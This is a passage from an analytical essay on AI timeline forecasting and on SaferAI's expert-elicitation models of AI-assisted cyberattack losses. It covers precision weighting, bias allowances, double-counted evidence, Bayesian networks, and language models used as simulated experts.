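The October figure for 80% matches Naam's partly by luck. The calculation extrapolates a curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks, and a success rate of 38% instead of 35% on the longest tasks would have changed the answer to 6.5 minutes. The 50% figures are safer because they lie closer to the data. Still, the check supports Naam's broad claim that agents are much less reliable on real research than the benchmark estimates imply.

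It also explains how he can disagree with the steeper charts about the speed of the same progress. Agents got much better at long tasks, which they now complete fairly often, but their reliability on short ones may hardly have changed. Google has published figures for only one period, so nobody can use them to calculate a trend.

The best reply to Naam is that METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, whereas OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know the work. Naam acknowledges that METR expected an expert in the particular field to be as much as ten times faster. If experts are the full ten times faster, the gap shrinks from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. The rest may reflect the messiness of the work, but it also includes any error in the five-point rule, which has to be extrapolated beyond the longest horizons that METR has measured.

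The comparison also lacks a human baseline. A researcher who hands an unclear four-hour task to a capable colleague will also get a usable result less than 80% of the time. Without knowing how often people succeed at the same tasks on the first attempt, a reader cannot tell how much of the failure is due to the agents rather than the tasks.

Finally, the average success rate can change because the mix of tasks changes. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from 50% to 70% would raise the average from 52% to 63%, although no agent had improved. The mix is just as likely to shift toward harder tasks, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant that has done well, and that would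 hide real progress. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. It could largely remove the problem by keeping a fixed sample of past tasks and running each new model on them.

The right figure for a model depends on what the AI in the scenario does. If it works alone inside a company with nobody checking its output, the workplace figures at 80% success or higher are the closer match. Their slow growth since March is a reason to expect AI to reach that stage later than the benchmark charts suggest. If people supervise the AI and correct its mistakes, as they do in the uplift model, the 50% figures are more relevant. Their doubling time of five months equals Kokotajlo's value for *d*, but this is not independent support for his estimate, because nobody has established how much uplift a doubling of the horizon brings.

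## Combining an expert estimate with data on the same quantity

Some inputs have both an expert estimate and a measurement. For the doubling time *d* in the uplift model, Anthropic's staff surveys suggest 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo settled on 5 after weighing the surveys against other researchers' impressions. He did this in his head rather than with a formula, which would have shown readers how much weight the surveys got.

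A modeller can treat the expert's estimate as a prior and update it on the data, with or without discounting the data first. The modeller can also treat the expert as one more imperfect measurement, or keep the two estimates separate and give each a weight. The choice can change the forecast date of the Automated Coder by several months.

### The expert's estimate as a prior

Suppose an expert who has not seen the surveys gives a median of 5 months for *d*, while the surveys give an estimate of 3.5 months. Assume that, on the natural-log scale, the expert's belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35 and the survey estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25. Both spreads are illustrative.

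The posterior is then also a bell curve. Its centre is an average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. The expert's precision is 1/0.35² = 8.2 and the surveys' is 1/0.25² = 16, so

centre = (8.2 × ln 5 + 16 × ln 3.5) / (8.2 + 16) = 1.373

standard deviation = 1 / √(8.2 + 16) = 0.20

Converting back from logarithms gives a doubling time of about 3.95 months. The surveys get two-thirds of the weight because they are more precise. With the other inputs at Kokotajlo's medians, the wait for an Automated Coder falls from 21.2 months to 16.8, which moves the date from May 2028 to January 2028.

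This method is suitable when the expert formed an opinion without the data, and the data measure the input itself with errors of a known size. The last condition is the hardest to meet. According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's August update, the 3.5-month doubling time comes from only two surveys. The first, on the model Sonnet 4.5, gave a median uplift of 1.25 among the 30 staff who used the coding agent Claude Code most. The second, on Mythos Preview, gave a geometric mean of 4. The surveys used different averages and may have covered different groups of people. If the first figure had been 1.5, the same calculation would have given a doubling time of about 4.9 months, so a standard deviation of 0.25 is probably too small.

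### Discounting the data

Staff may have exaggerated more in one survey than in the other, which would distort the doubling time. The modeller can allow for this by adding a second source of error. With a standard deviation of 0.4 for the bias, the surveys' total standard deviation becomes

√(0.25² + 0.4²) = 0.47

An allowance of 0.4 means the modeller is about two-thirds sure that the bias distorts the doubling time by less than a factor of 1.5. With this allowance, the surveys' share of the weight drops from 66% to 36%, the combined doubling time rises to 4.4 months, and the wait becomes 18.7 months.

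The allowance assumes that the bias is as likely to shorten the doubling time as to lengthen it. A modeller who thinks that staff have probably become more prone to exaggerate should also raise the survey estimate itself. Raising it from 3.5 to 4.2 months, for example, gives a combined estimate of 4.7 months and a wait of 20 months.

Another way to discount data is to use a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the data to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 0.5, a hundred observations count as fifty. Statisticians then use the result as the prior for newer or more relevant data. In the example, a power of 0.28 reduces the surveys' precision from 16 to 4.5 and gives the same 4.4 months as the bias allowance.

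The power prior and the bias allowance give increasingly different results as data accumulate. If Anthropic surveyed ever more employees, the discounted precision under a power prior would keep growing, and the combined estimate would approach the surveys' result. With the bias allowance, the surveys' standard deviation could never fall below 0.4. The allowance is therefore better for self-reports, because surveying more people does not make them less prone to exaggerate. A power prior is better for sound measurements from a neighbouring case, such as last year's tools or another company's programmers, when the modeller can't say how that case differs from the one being modelled.

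### The expert as a measuring instrument

Both calculations so far accept the expert's stated uncertainty. The decision analysts Robert Winkler and Peter Morris developed an alternative in the 1960s and 1970s. The modeller starts with their own prior, treats the expert's answer as data, and estimates how likely this expert would be to say "5 months" if the truth were 3 months, or 8. These probabilities form a likelihood like any other.

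This helps when the modeller knows something about the expert's record. Without a track record, the modeller also has to guess how reliable the expert is. Suppose the expert's past ranges were only half as wide as they should have been, so the modeller doubles the standard deviation to 0.7. If the modeller has almost no opinion of their own and keeps the bias allowance for the surveys, the combined value is 3.9 months, almost the same as in the first calculation, but the 90% range is twice as wide.

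The method can also handle errors that tend to go in the same direction. An expert who gets most of their impressions from engineers at Anthropic will probably be wrong when the surveys are wrong. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the expert's original spread of 0.35 and the surveys' 0.25 combine to 0.24, so the expert adds almost nothing to the surveys.

### Weights on separate answers

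Precision weighting assumes that both sources are imperfect readings of the same value. Sometimes the more realistic worry is that one of them measures the wrong thing altogether. The modeller can then average the two distributions, as with experts who hold rival theories. The last row of this table does so with equal weights:

| Method | Median of *d* | 90% range | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
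| Expert alone | 5 months | 2.8 to 8.9 | 21.2 months |
| Surveys alone | 3.5 months | 2.3 to 5.3 | 14.9 months |
| Expert as prior, surveys at face value | 3.95 months | 2.8 to 5.5 | 16.8 months |
| The same, with a bias allowance | 4.4 months | 2.8 to 7.0 | 18.7 months |
| Overconfident expert, with a bias allowance | 3.9 months | 2.1 to 7.4 | 16.6 months |
| Equal weights on each distribution | 4.1 months | 2.5 to 7.8 | 17.2 months |

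The combined medians differ by half a month, but the upper ends of the ranges differ by more than two months. The lower ends, where the methods nearly agree, matter more to a user who worries about being too late. A company deciding how long it may need to keep its human engineers should look at the upper ends.

### Evidence counted twice

The example assumed that the expert had not seen the surveys, but Kokotajlo had, so his estimate of 5 months already combines them with other evidence. Updating it on the same surveys would move the forecast date of the Automated Coder more than four months earlier, even though nobody had learned anything new.

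Running the formula backwards shows what such an expert must have believed before seeing the surveys. If the final view is 5 months with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the expert discounted the surveys for bias as above, subtracting the surveys' precision leaves an earlier view of about 7.7 months with a standard deviation of 0.52. Combining that earlier view with the surveys gives 5 months again, so the right value of *d* for Kokotajlo's own forecast is 5, and the wait is 21.2 months.

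Running the formula backwards also checks for consistency. If we take the surveys at face value, the subtraction gives 8.2 − 16, which is negative. An expert who fully accepted such precise data would be less uncertain, so either the expert discounted the surveys or one of the spreads is wrong.

It is simpler to ask experts for their estimates before showing them the data. If they have already seen the data, the modeller can use their estimate as the final value or update it only on evidence that appeared later.

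Opinions can overlap in the same way. The two researchers Kokotajlo deferred to were Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, so a panel of all three would count Greenblatt's impression once in his own answer and again in Kokotajlo's. Public evidence can also be counted twice. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth among its evidence about the pace of progress, and by August, revenue was also an input to the group's model. A forecaster who moved the model's dates earlier because of Anthropic's revenue growth would have counted that growth twice.

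### Several indicators from one company

In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated uplift at Anthropic from the amount of code the company's contributors merged per day, which was eight times the 2021 to 2024 level. Coding is only part of research, so research output grew less than that. In one standard economic formula, if coding once took half of a researcher's time, eight times the code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Every formula METR tried gave a multiplier above 2. All of them assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, although AI systems may write longer code than people do.

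METR's figure may not be independent support for the staff surveys, even though METR counted code rather than opinions. Engineers who watch AI produce large amounts of code will probably report a large speed-up, whether or not the code is worth much. Mistaking the amount of code for its value could therefore inflate both figures.

Suppose each indicator from a company has its own error of 0.25 and they all share a bias of 0.4. The average of ten indicators has a standard deviation of

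√(0.4² + 0.25²/10) = 0.41

A single indicator has a standard deviation of 0.47, so the other nine barely reduce the uncertainty. A modeller who treated all ten as independent would calculate 0.15 and be far too confident. One good measurement from another company would help more than a tenth indicator from the first.

### When expert and data disagree

Before combining two estimates, it is worth checking whether they could plausibly describe the same quantity. On the log scale, divide the distance between them by their joint standard deviation:

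gap = |ln 5 − ln 3.5| / √(0.35² + 0.25²) = 0.83

A gap below 1 is unremarkable. If the surveys had given 1.5 months, the gap would be 2.8, which would happen by chance about once in 200 times. Precision weighting would still give a combined estimate of 2.3 months, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 3.1. That range excludes both the expert's estimate and the surveys'. On the log scale, it is also exactly as wide as when the two estimates nearly agreed, because the formula for the spread doesn't include the distance between them.

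When the expert estimate and the data conflict sharply, the modeller should first look for a mistake, such as a misread definition. If there isn't one, distributions with heavier tails are safer than bell curves. If only the expert's prior has heavy tails, the posterior will be close to the data. If the likelihood has them too, the posterior may have two peaks, and the modeller should run the model once for each peak.

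METR's report on Anthropic implied a speed-up of 1.7, which conflicted with earlier forecasts. Lifland and colleagues found that their August model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with the most aggressive of the authors' settings, Kokotajlo's. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The conflict looks milder once METR's own uncertainty is included. Suppose, as an invented example, that the prior for the speed-up has a median of 1.25 and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7. If METR's implied range of 1.23 to 2.4 is a 90% range around 1.7, the two estimates are only about 1.1 standard deviations apart when both uncertainties are counted. The combined estimate is about 1.4, which is well above what forecasters had expected but well below 1.7.

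Lifland and colleagues handled the conflict by keeping only the simulated histories in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Filtering is a valid form of Bayesian updating, but if the filter keeps only histories very close to 1.7, this amounts to treating METR's guess as nearly exact. The result also depends on rare combinations of inputs that a modeller has had little reason to examine before. The group then looked for the assumptions that had made its model too slow.

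### How the AI Futures Model works

The three-input uplift model is a simplification of this larger one, in which the growth of uplift has causes. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. Human engineers and AI systems together supply coding labour, which lets a company carry out experiments faster.
2. Coding labour, computing power for experiments and research taste determine how much useful research gets done. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
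3. Research makes the company's software more efficient, though each further gain takes more effort as ideas become harder to find.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute.
5. More effective compute lets AI automate more of the coding and improves its research taste, which adds to the research in the next round.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. After that, more coding labour helps less and less, because computing power limits experiments. The fastest simulated runs usually need research taste to improve faster than ideas become harder to find. In August the group added the time needed to train a new model with improved methods, which made very fast runs less likely.

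Some of the model's inputs come from data, and its authors call the rest intuitive guesses. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 inputs in all. One of the most important is the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. Nobody can measure it directly, so the August version has three ways to estimate it:

| Method | What it extrapolates | Judgement it needs |
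|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's task lengths | The task length that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and whether doublings become easier |
| Coding uplift | Growth of (uplift − 1) | Present uplift and its doubling time |
| Revenue | Yearly revenue of the leading AI developer | The revenue that such a company would have on reaching the milestone |

The time-horizon method was the original one, but an AI system good enough to replace all programmers might have no finite horizon. If horizons eventually become infinite, the forecast date for such a system depends on how soon the curve begins to bend upward. Kwa found that changing the input that controls this bend could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

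The uplift method adjusts the range of difficulty among coding tasks until the model matches both today's uplift and how fast uplift is growing. The model can then calculate when AI will be able to do even the hardest tasks. Uplift at the milestone is therefore an output of this model, whereas it is an input, *U*, to the small model.

A reader commenting on the August post questioned the link between uplift and the milestone, because a programmer who becomes 20 times faster may still be indispensable. In a simple model where automated tasks take no time, an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work and people do the other 5%. If nothing ships without that 5%, the company still needs its engineers. This is a fair objection to inferring a date directly from *U*. The full model addresses it by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task, but today's uplift provides little evidence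 about the hardest tasks.

The revenue method relies on a past trend in which revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors expect this growth to slow, and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

### Each author's weights

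The August update averages the distributions from the three methods, using weights that each author chooses separately. Uplift gets the most weight because, according to the update, its value at the milestone is less uncertain than that of revenue or time horizon, and (uplift − 1) seems to grow more steadily than time horizon as effective compute rises. The update acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure.

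Suppose the uplift method gives a 60% probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, the time-horizon method gives 50%, and the revenue method gives 55%. With invented weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, respectively, the average is 57%. Equal weights would give 55%. If the time-horizon method gave 10% instead, the averages would be 47% and 42%. The weights matter mainly when the methods disagree. Nobody can yet check the weights against the milestone, but each method could be scored on nearer predictions, such as next year's revenue or task lengths.

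### What agreement among the methods is worth

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project saw this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness but stressed that it was still very uncertain. The agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, and he points out that he guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. The methods also use different kinds of evidence (test results, employees' opinions and customers' spending), which can be misleading for different reasons.

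But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland looked at the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. The time-horizon method is especially open to this bias, because changing one input can move its date by two decades, enough to fit a wide range of expectations.

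Some agreement would also arise without bias, because when a quantity grows exponentially and fast, the date it reaches a threshold depends little on where the threshold is set. A company with revenue of $60 billion that grows sixfold a year would reach $1 trillion in 19 months and $3 trillion in 26. Two forecasters could therefore disagree threefold about the revenue that marks an Automated Coder and give dates only seven months apart. In the uplift model, raising *U* from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. Agreement between the methods is therefore mostly evidence that all three quantities are growing fast.

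The methods also run inside the same model, so they share its forecasts of computing power and of how much AI speeds up research, although they locate the Automated Coder differently. As of August, the group had not updated its forecasts of computing power and other research inputs since December. If effective compute grows more slowly than the model's forecast, all three dates will be too early.

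Suppose all three methods share an error with a standard deviation of 15 months, and each also has a separate, independent error with a standard deviation of 10 months. Each date then has a standard deviation of about 18 months, and their average has one of about 16. If the methods were fully independent but each date were just as uncertain, the standard deviation of the average would be about 10 months. Close agreement among the three dates suggests that the separate errors are small, but it doesn't indicate how large the shared error is.

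Brendan Halstead, a co-author, made a more cautious adjustment than Kokotajlo. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of factors the model might have missed. His wider distribution is easier to defend because the three methods have so much in common. METR's November estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that all three methods may have shared an error in the other direction, by understating how much AI was already speeding up research.

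Kwa's model is a somewhat more independent check. It has eight inputs and leaves out time horizons and research taste, and Kwa assumes that AI never fully automates the work. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. He concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. However, he took many of his input values from other timeline models and from asking around, so the two models share some guesses even though their equations differ. The test would be stronger if a team chose its inputs from other companies' data and wrote them down before seeing any dates.

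## A full case: estimating losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks

The uplift model produces a date, but a regulator setting a safety threshold needs an estimate of harm, such as the extra losses that criminals would cause each year with a more capable AI system. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, tried to estimate these losses for cyberattacks in three 2025 papers, two of them with outside co-authors. The team published much of its arithmetic, so readers can trace a number from its source towards the result and see where errors could arise.

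### A pilot with five puzzles

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began by asking cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop working malware with an AI system's help. Developing the malware was one step in a six-part scenario about an attack on a large American company. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the probability without AI at 25%.

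The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed that it was the hardest puzzle the AI could solve and estimated the group's chance of success. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

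The team invited twenty experts, and nine attended. Two left halfway through, and the team excluded two others who had misread the question, so the estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from five people. One workshop participant also co-wrote the paper.

The experts worked in two groups that did not hear each other's discussions. Their final answers were:

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI solves | Group A | Group B | Average of all answers |
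|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 70% to 75% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise this as a 30% to 35% chance with the AI systems of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a system that solves all of Cybench. But on the hardest puzzle, no expert's final answer was between 38% and 70%, so the average of 58% again matches no expert's view. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill that a strong AI system would supply. Group B thought that the puzzles were tidy and isolated, unlike real malware development, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

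Discussion seems to have widened this split. On the 244-minute puzzle, the groups' averages were 52% and 34% before they talked, and 58% and 33% afterwards. Each expert heard only their own group's arguments, so some of the difference may depend on who happened to be in which group. Another round with mixed groups would have shown how much of the difference remained.

The researchers list other weaknesses. Some participants felt pressure to raise their answer with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The question also did not specify how well the company defended itself, or whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The paper concludes that building more puzzles of the same kind would not help, since the experts disagreed mainly about what the puzzles imply for real crime. That is the right lesson from the pilot, though the larger study that followed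 still relied on the same kind of inference.

### From one step to nine scenarios

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* extends the approach from one step to a whole scenario. Its six steps, as the team applied them to cyberattacks, are:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine combinations. They range from an amateur who redirects company invoices to a leading state's cyber unit that steals weapons designs.
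2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. **Estimate a baseline.** Crime statistics, case studies and expert review supply values for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. **Choose indicators.** Of two dozen security benchmarks, the team used Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
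5. **Link indicators to quantities.** Experts estimate each quantity again, on the assumption that attackers have an AI system of a stated benchmark ability.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation turns them into a distribution for yearly losses.

The calculation behind the last step is

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The team kept only realistic scenarios that had happened often and in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This was a sensible use of scarce expert time, but it means that the share of the nine scenarios in which AI raises losses is not an estimate of the share across all cybercrime.

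### Tracing the number of attackers

The most fully documented scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* derives its baseline number of attackers as follows. Suppliers of ransomware work with affiliates, who carry out the attacks. The team assumed that the three largest suppliers have 150 affiliates each and that five smaller ones have 50 each, which makes 700. It then narrowed these down:

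| Affiliates that | Share kept | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Are organised teams of about ten people | About a third | 200 |
| Attack businesses of the chosen size | 40% | 80 |
| Both lock and steal the data | 40% | 32 |
| Get in by the route that the scenario assumes | 29% | About 10 |

Some of these shares are little better than guesses. Published figures conflicted on how often criminals both lock and steal data, and the team chose 40% because it was the easiest to use directly. Another of its sources reports data theft in 83% of ransomware cases. That figure measures something slightly different, but using it would have raised the estimate from 10 teams to 19.

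The team chose 1 and 40 for the 5% and 95% quantiles by taking low or high values for several shares at once. If errors in the shares are unrelated, they would rarely all be low or all be high, so the range allows generously for uncertainty in the shares. But both calculations assume a total of 700, so the range leaves out uncertainty in that total, which is one of the main reasons the baseline could be wrong.

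The next step is to specify which level of AI the attackers have. For the number of attackers, the relevant benchmark is BountyBench. In the best published result the team knew of, an OpenAI coding agent had found five of the flaws. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team ranked 47 tasks with a language model's help and asked a security expert to check part of the ranking. The five solved tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st.

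An expert can answer a question about an AI system that solves everything up to a certain difficulty, but this system had not followed that order. The team therefore added up the five ranks, which gives 113, and looked for the longest run of tasks from the bottom of the list whose ranks add up to no more than that:

1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

Adding task 15 would bring the total above 113, so the team treated the agent as able to do tasks 1 to 14. The agent had solved only two of those tasks, but it had also solved three much harder ones. The rule trades hard tasks against easy ones in an arbitrary way. The agent also had three attempts at each task.

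The human experts had given estimates for only five BountyBench tasks, which did not include task 14, so the team used the nearest easier task that the experts had considered. This task is ranked 13th in the paper's text but 16th in its table. If the table is correct, the team should have used task 3 under its rule, and the human estimates for the AI of the time would probably be lower.

The team approached 43 experts, and nine of them then estimated how the quantities would change. Those who expected the number of attackers to grow argued that AI would let new groups start without an established supplier, or lead existing groups to attack smaller businesses. Others replied that technical skill is not the main barrier. A newcomer needs a reputation among criminals, and one supplier had required a deposit of one bitcoin. For this scenario alone, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at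 five levels of AI ability, or 50 judgements per round, each with a range and a reason.

### How the estimate enters the network

The team represents each scenario as a Bayesian network. The benchmark level is at the top, with arrows to the quantities that depend on it. For a quantity such as the number of attackers, the software fits a curve with a lower limit, an upper limit and a peak at the most likely value. Its mean is

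mean = (lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) / 6

A curve of this kind running from 0 to about 70 roughly fits the baseline of 1, 10 and 40. Its mean is (0 + 40 + 70) / 6, or about 18 attackers, which is nearly twice the most likely number, and this difference matters for the results.

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that expert's curves. If the expert expects both more attackers and more damage, the run therefore reflects both expectations, as in the separate runs for each camp described earlier. The network calculates an attack's overall chance of success by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its steps.

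Multiplying the most likely baseline values for the technical steps gives a success rate of 6.4%, but the team assumes about 10% when estimating how often each group attacks. Crime reports suggested about 35 successful attacks per group per year, which would take 350 attempts at a 10% success rate. The team gave more weight to an estimate of 150 attempts, based on how much work ten people can do, and settled on 200. At a 6.4% success rate, 200 attempts give about 13 successes, little more than a third of the number in the crime reports. At least one of these inputs is probably inaccurate, and the team could have found the mismatch with this simple check before any expert considered AI.

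To save effort, the experts did not re-estimate any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. The probabilities of four steps in this scenario (85%, 90%, 90% and 85%) therefore stay fixed however capable the AI becomes. If AI made all four steps certain, there would be 1.7 times as many successful attacks, so the shortcut could omit a substantial effect.

### What the nine networks produced

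The team compared two levels of AI with the baseline. "State of the art" meant the best benchmark results available in October 2025. "Saturation" meant an AI system that can reliably do all the benchmark tasks in the model. Expected losses were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the state of the art, and rose further at saturation. The largest proportional rise at the state of the art was in the scenario of invoice fraud by amateurs. The team found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones.

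Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. The team offers two explanations. The estimates for these scenarios came from language models, and they allowed for the possibility that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

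The second explanation can account for a fall even when the estimator believes that AI helps. Suppose the baseline is the curve above, with a most likely value of 10 attackers and a mean of 18. An estimator says that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a narrower curve, from 5 to 25. Its mean is (5 + 48 + 25) / 6 = 13, so the simulation records a drop from 18 to 13. Such a drop is an error in the method and is not evidence about espionage. The team could largely avoid it by asking each estimator for a multiplier on the baseline, so that the baseline's uncertainty carries over.

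The team divides a rise in losses among the four quantities by comparing the logarithms of the factors by which they grow. If AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and damage by 1.1, losses rise about fourfold. The shares are then 29%, 13%, 50% and 7%. In the results, no single quantity dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, because the estimators expected that more attacks would increase the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. Any quantity that fell by the mechanism above would also distort these shares.

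The four quantities contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total losses, and knowing any one of them exactly would leave most of that uncertainty. The distributions widened as AI ability rose. The error bars in the paper's charts cover only the middle half of each distribution, so they look narrower than the 90% ranges used elsewhere in this field. In the ransomware scenario with human experts, the mean loss was above the top of that middle half, so more than three-quarters of the probability was below the mean. A small share of very large values pulled the mean up.

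These distributions describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss. A 10% chance that the average exceeds $1 billion is different from a 10% chance that next year's loss does, since a single year could contain one enormous attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* aims to support claims about the probability of exceeding a given yearly loss. The networks would need a separate model of rare, very costly attacks to support such claims.

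The calculation assumes that defenders do not respond and that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system, both of which make the estimated losses higher. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance of getting past a developer's safeguards. This factor should apply only to the increase in losses. If unrestricted AI would raise losses fourfold and 40% of attackers could get access, losses would rise to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 times the baseline. Multiplying the fourfold figure by 40% would give 1.6, which would be correct only if attackers without access to AI stopped attacking.

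The team rightly advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The relative results are more useful, but eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect.

### Language models as simulated experts

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than the team could obtain from people, so it had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five professional roles, such as malware analyst and network defence specialist. Each simulated expert received the baseline, worked through what a benchmark task involved, and gave an estimate with a range. A second round did not noticeably improve the answers, so the team used only one round. A human security expert checked all the results for implausible values.

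The ransomware scenario for smaller businesses had both kinds of expert, so the team could compare them:

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of steps | The reference | Within 6% of the humans on average, never more than 15% away |
| Attackers, attempts and damage | The reference | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Disagreement within the group | Larger | Smaller |
| Harder benchmark task | Higher total losses | Sometimes lower losses than for an easier task |
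| Uncertainty at higher AI ability | Grows | No clear pattern |

The increase in total losses was much larger with the human estimates, in some cases more than ten times as large. The table shows how this can happen even though the probabilities nearly match. If a simulated expert's values for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7% of the human figure. If each is 50% lower, the product is 12.5%.

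The close match on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups saw the same baseline values and a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a step starts at 70% and both groups think AI helps, their answers can differ by at most 30 percentage points, however different their reasons. The number of attackers has no such limit, and the two groups' estimates of it diverged.

The two groups also judged slightly different AI systems. For Cybench, the "state of the art" setting given to the simulated experts used a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes. The setting for the human experts used one that had taken 11 minutes, because they had answered questions about fewer puzzles. The human experts still predicted the larger increase in losses, so using the same puzzle for both groups would probably widen the gap.

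One language model played all five roles, so their opinions are not independent. They share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, which may explain why they disagreed so little. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had the Cybench score that defined the state of the art in this study, so it was partly estimating its own usefulness to criminals.

The human answers had problems too. The team expected experts whose estimates were far from the group's average to give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range had a mean of 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave an estimate only a third as large as the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate of one quantity for every level of AI ability.

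The comparison therefore measures only how well a language model imitates nine people on one scenario. It doesn't show that the people were right, since nobody knows the true effect of AI on these attacks. It also doesn't show that the model would imitate experts equally well on espionage or sabotage, where the evidence and the attackers are very different. Simulated experts are useful for finding badly worded questions and for a rough first run that shows which quantities deserve human attention, but the large gap in total losses is a good reason not to use them for final values yet.

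### From a benchmark score to a real attack

The weakest part of the calculation is the link from benchmark performance to real attacks. No dataset connects the two, so the network relies on experts' intuition for this link, and the pilot's two groups disagreed about it. The later study improved the procedure by giving experts more time, more detailed scenarios and a facilitated discussion, but it gave them no new evidence on this question.

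The link is especially weak for steps that involve people. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, yet the team had to use one of them to estimate whether a victim would pay. Many of the human experts found it hard to conclude anything about a negotiation from a technical puzzle. The invoice fraud scenario has the same weakness, although it produced the largest rise at the state of the art. The simulated experts justified that rise by saying that AI can write personalised emails and research its targets. That claim may well be true, but it comes from the language model's general knowledge and doesn't depend on the benchmark score.

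A controlled trial could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers could ask teams with the skills of a typical criminal group to attempt one step of an attack on a closed test network, and randomly choose which teams may use AI. Even a small trial could settle a large disagreement. For an AI system that solves the pilot's hardest puzzle, Group A expected about 72% of attackers to succeed and Group B expected 38%. By the usual statistical standards, about 16 teams would be enough to distinguish between these forecasts. But detecting a rise from 25% to 35% would take about 330 teams with AI and as many without.

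The team rightly points out that trials have limits. They can test only AI systems that already exist, and researchers cannot recruit a hostile state's best cyber unit. Trials also measure the chance of success and provide little evidence about how many criminals will take up the technology. A reasonable compromise would be to run trials on a few steps at two or three levels of AI ability and use the results to correct the experts' estimates for the rest.

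Incident data would measure the number of attacks and the damage more directly, but the records are poor. Attackers seldom reveal their failures, and victims often conceal attacks or never notice them. Other changes can also hide the effect of AI. In the team's figures, the average payout to affiliates of the ransomware supplier LockBit fell from about $30,000 to about $5,000 after police disrupted its operations. If AI had doubled what these criminals could extract over the same period, the yearly totals would still have fallen steeply. Investigators would need to record whether each attacker used AI, and for which step, before anyone could test the model against such data.

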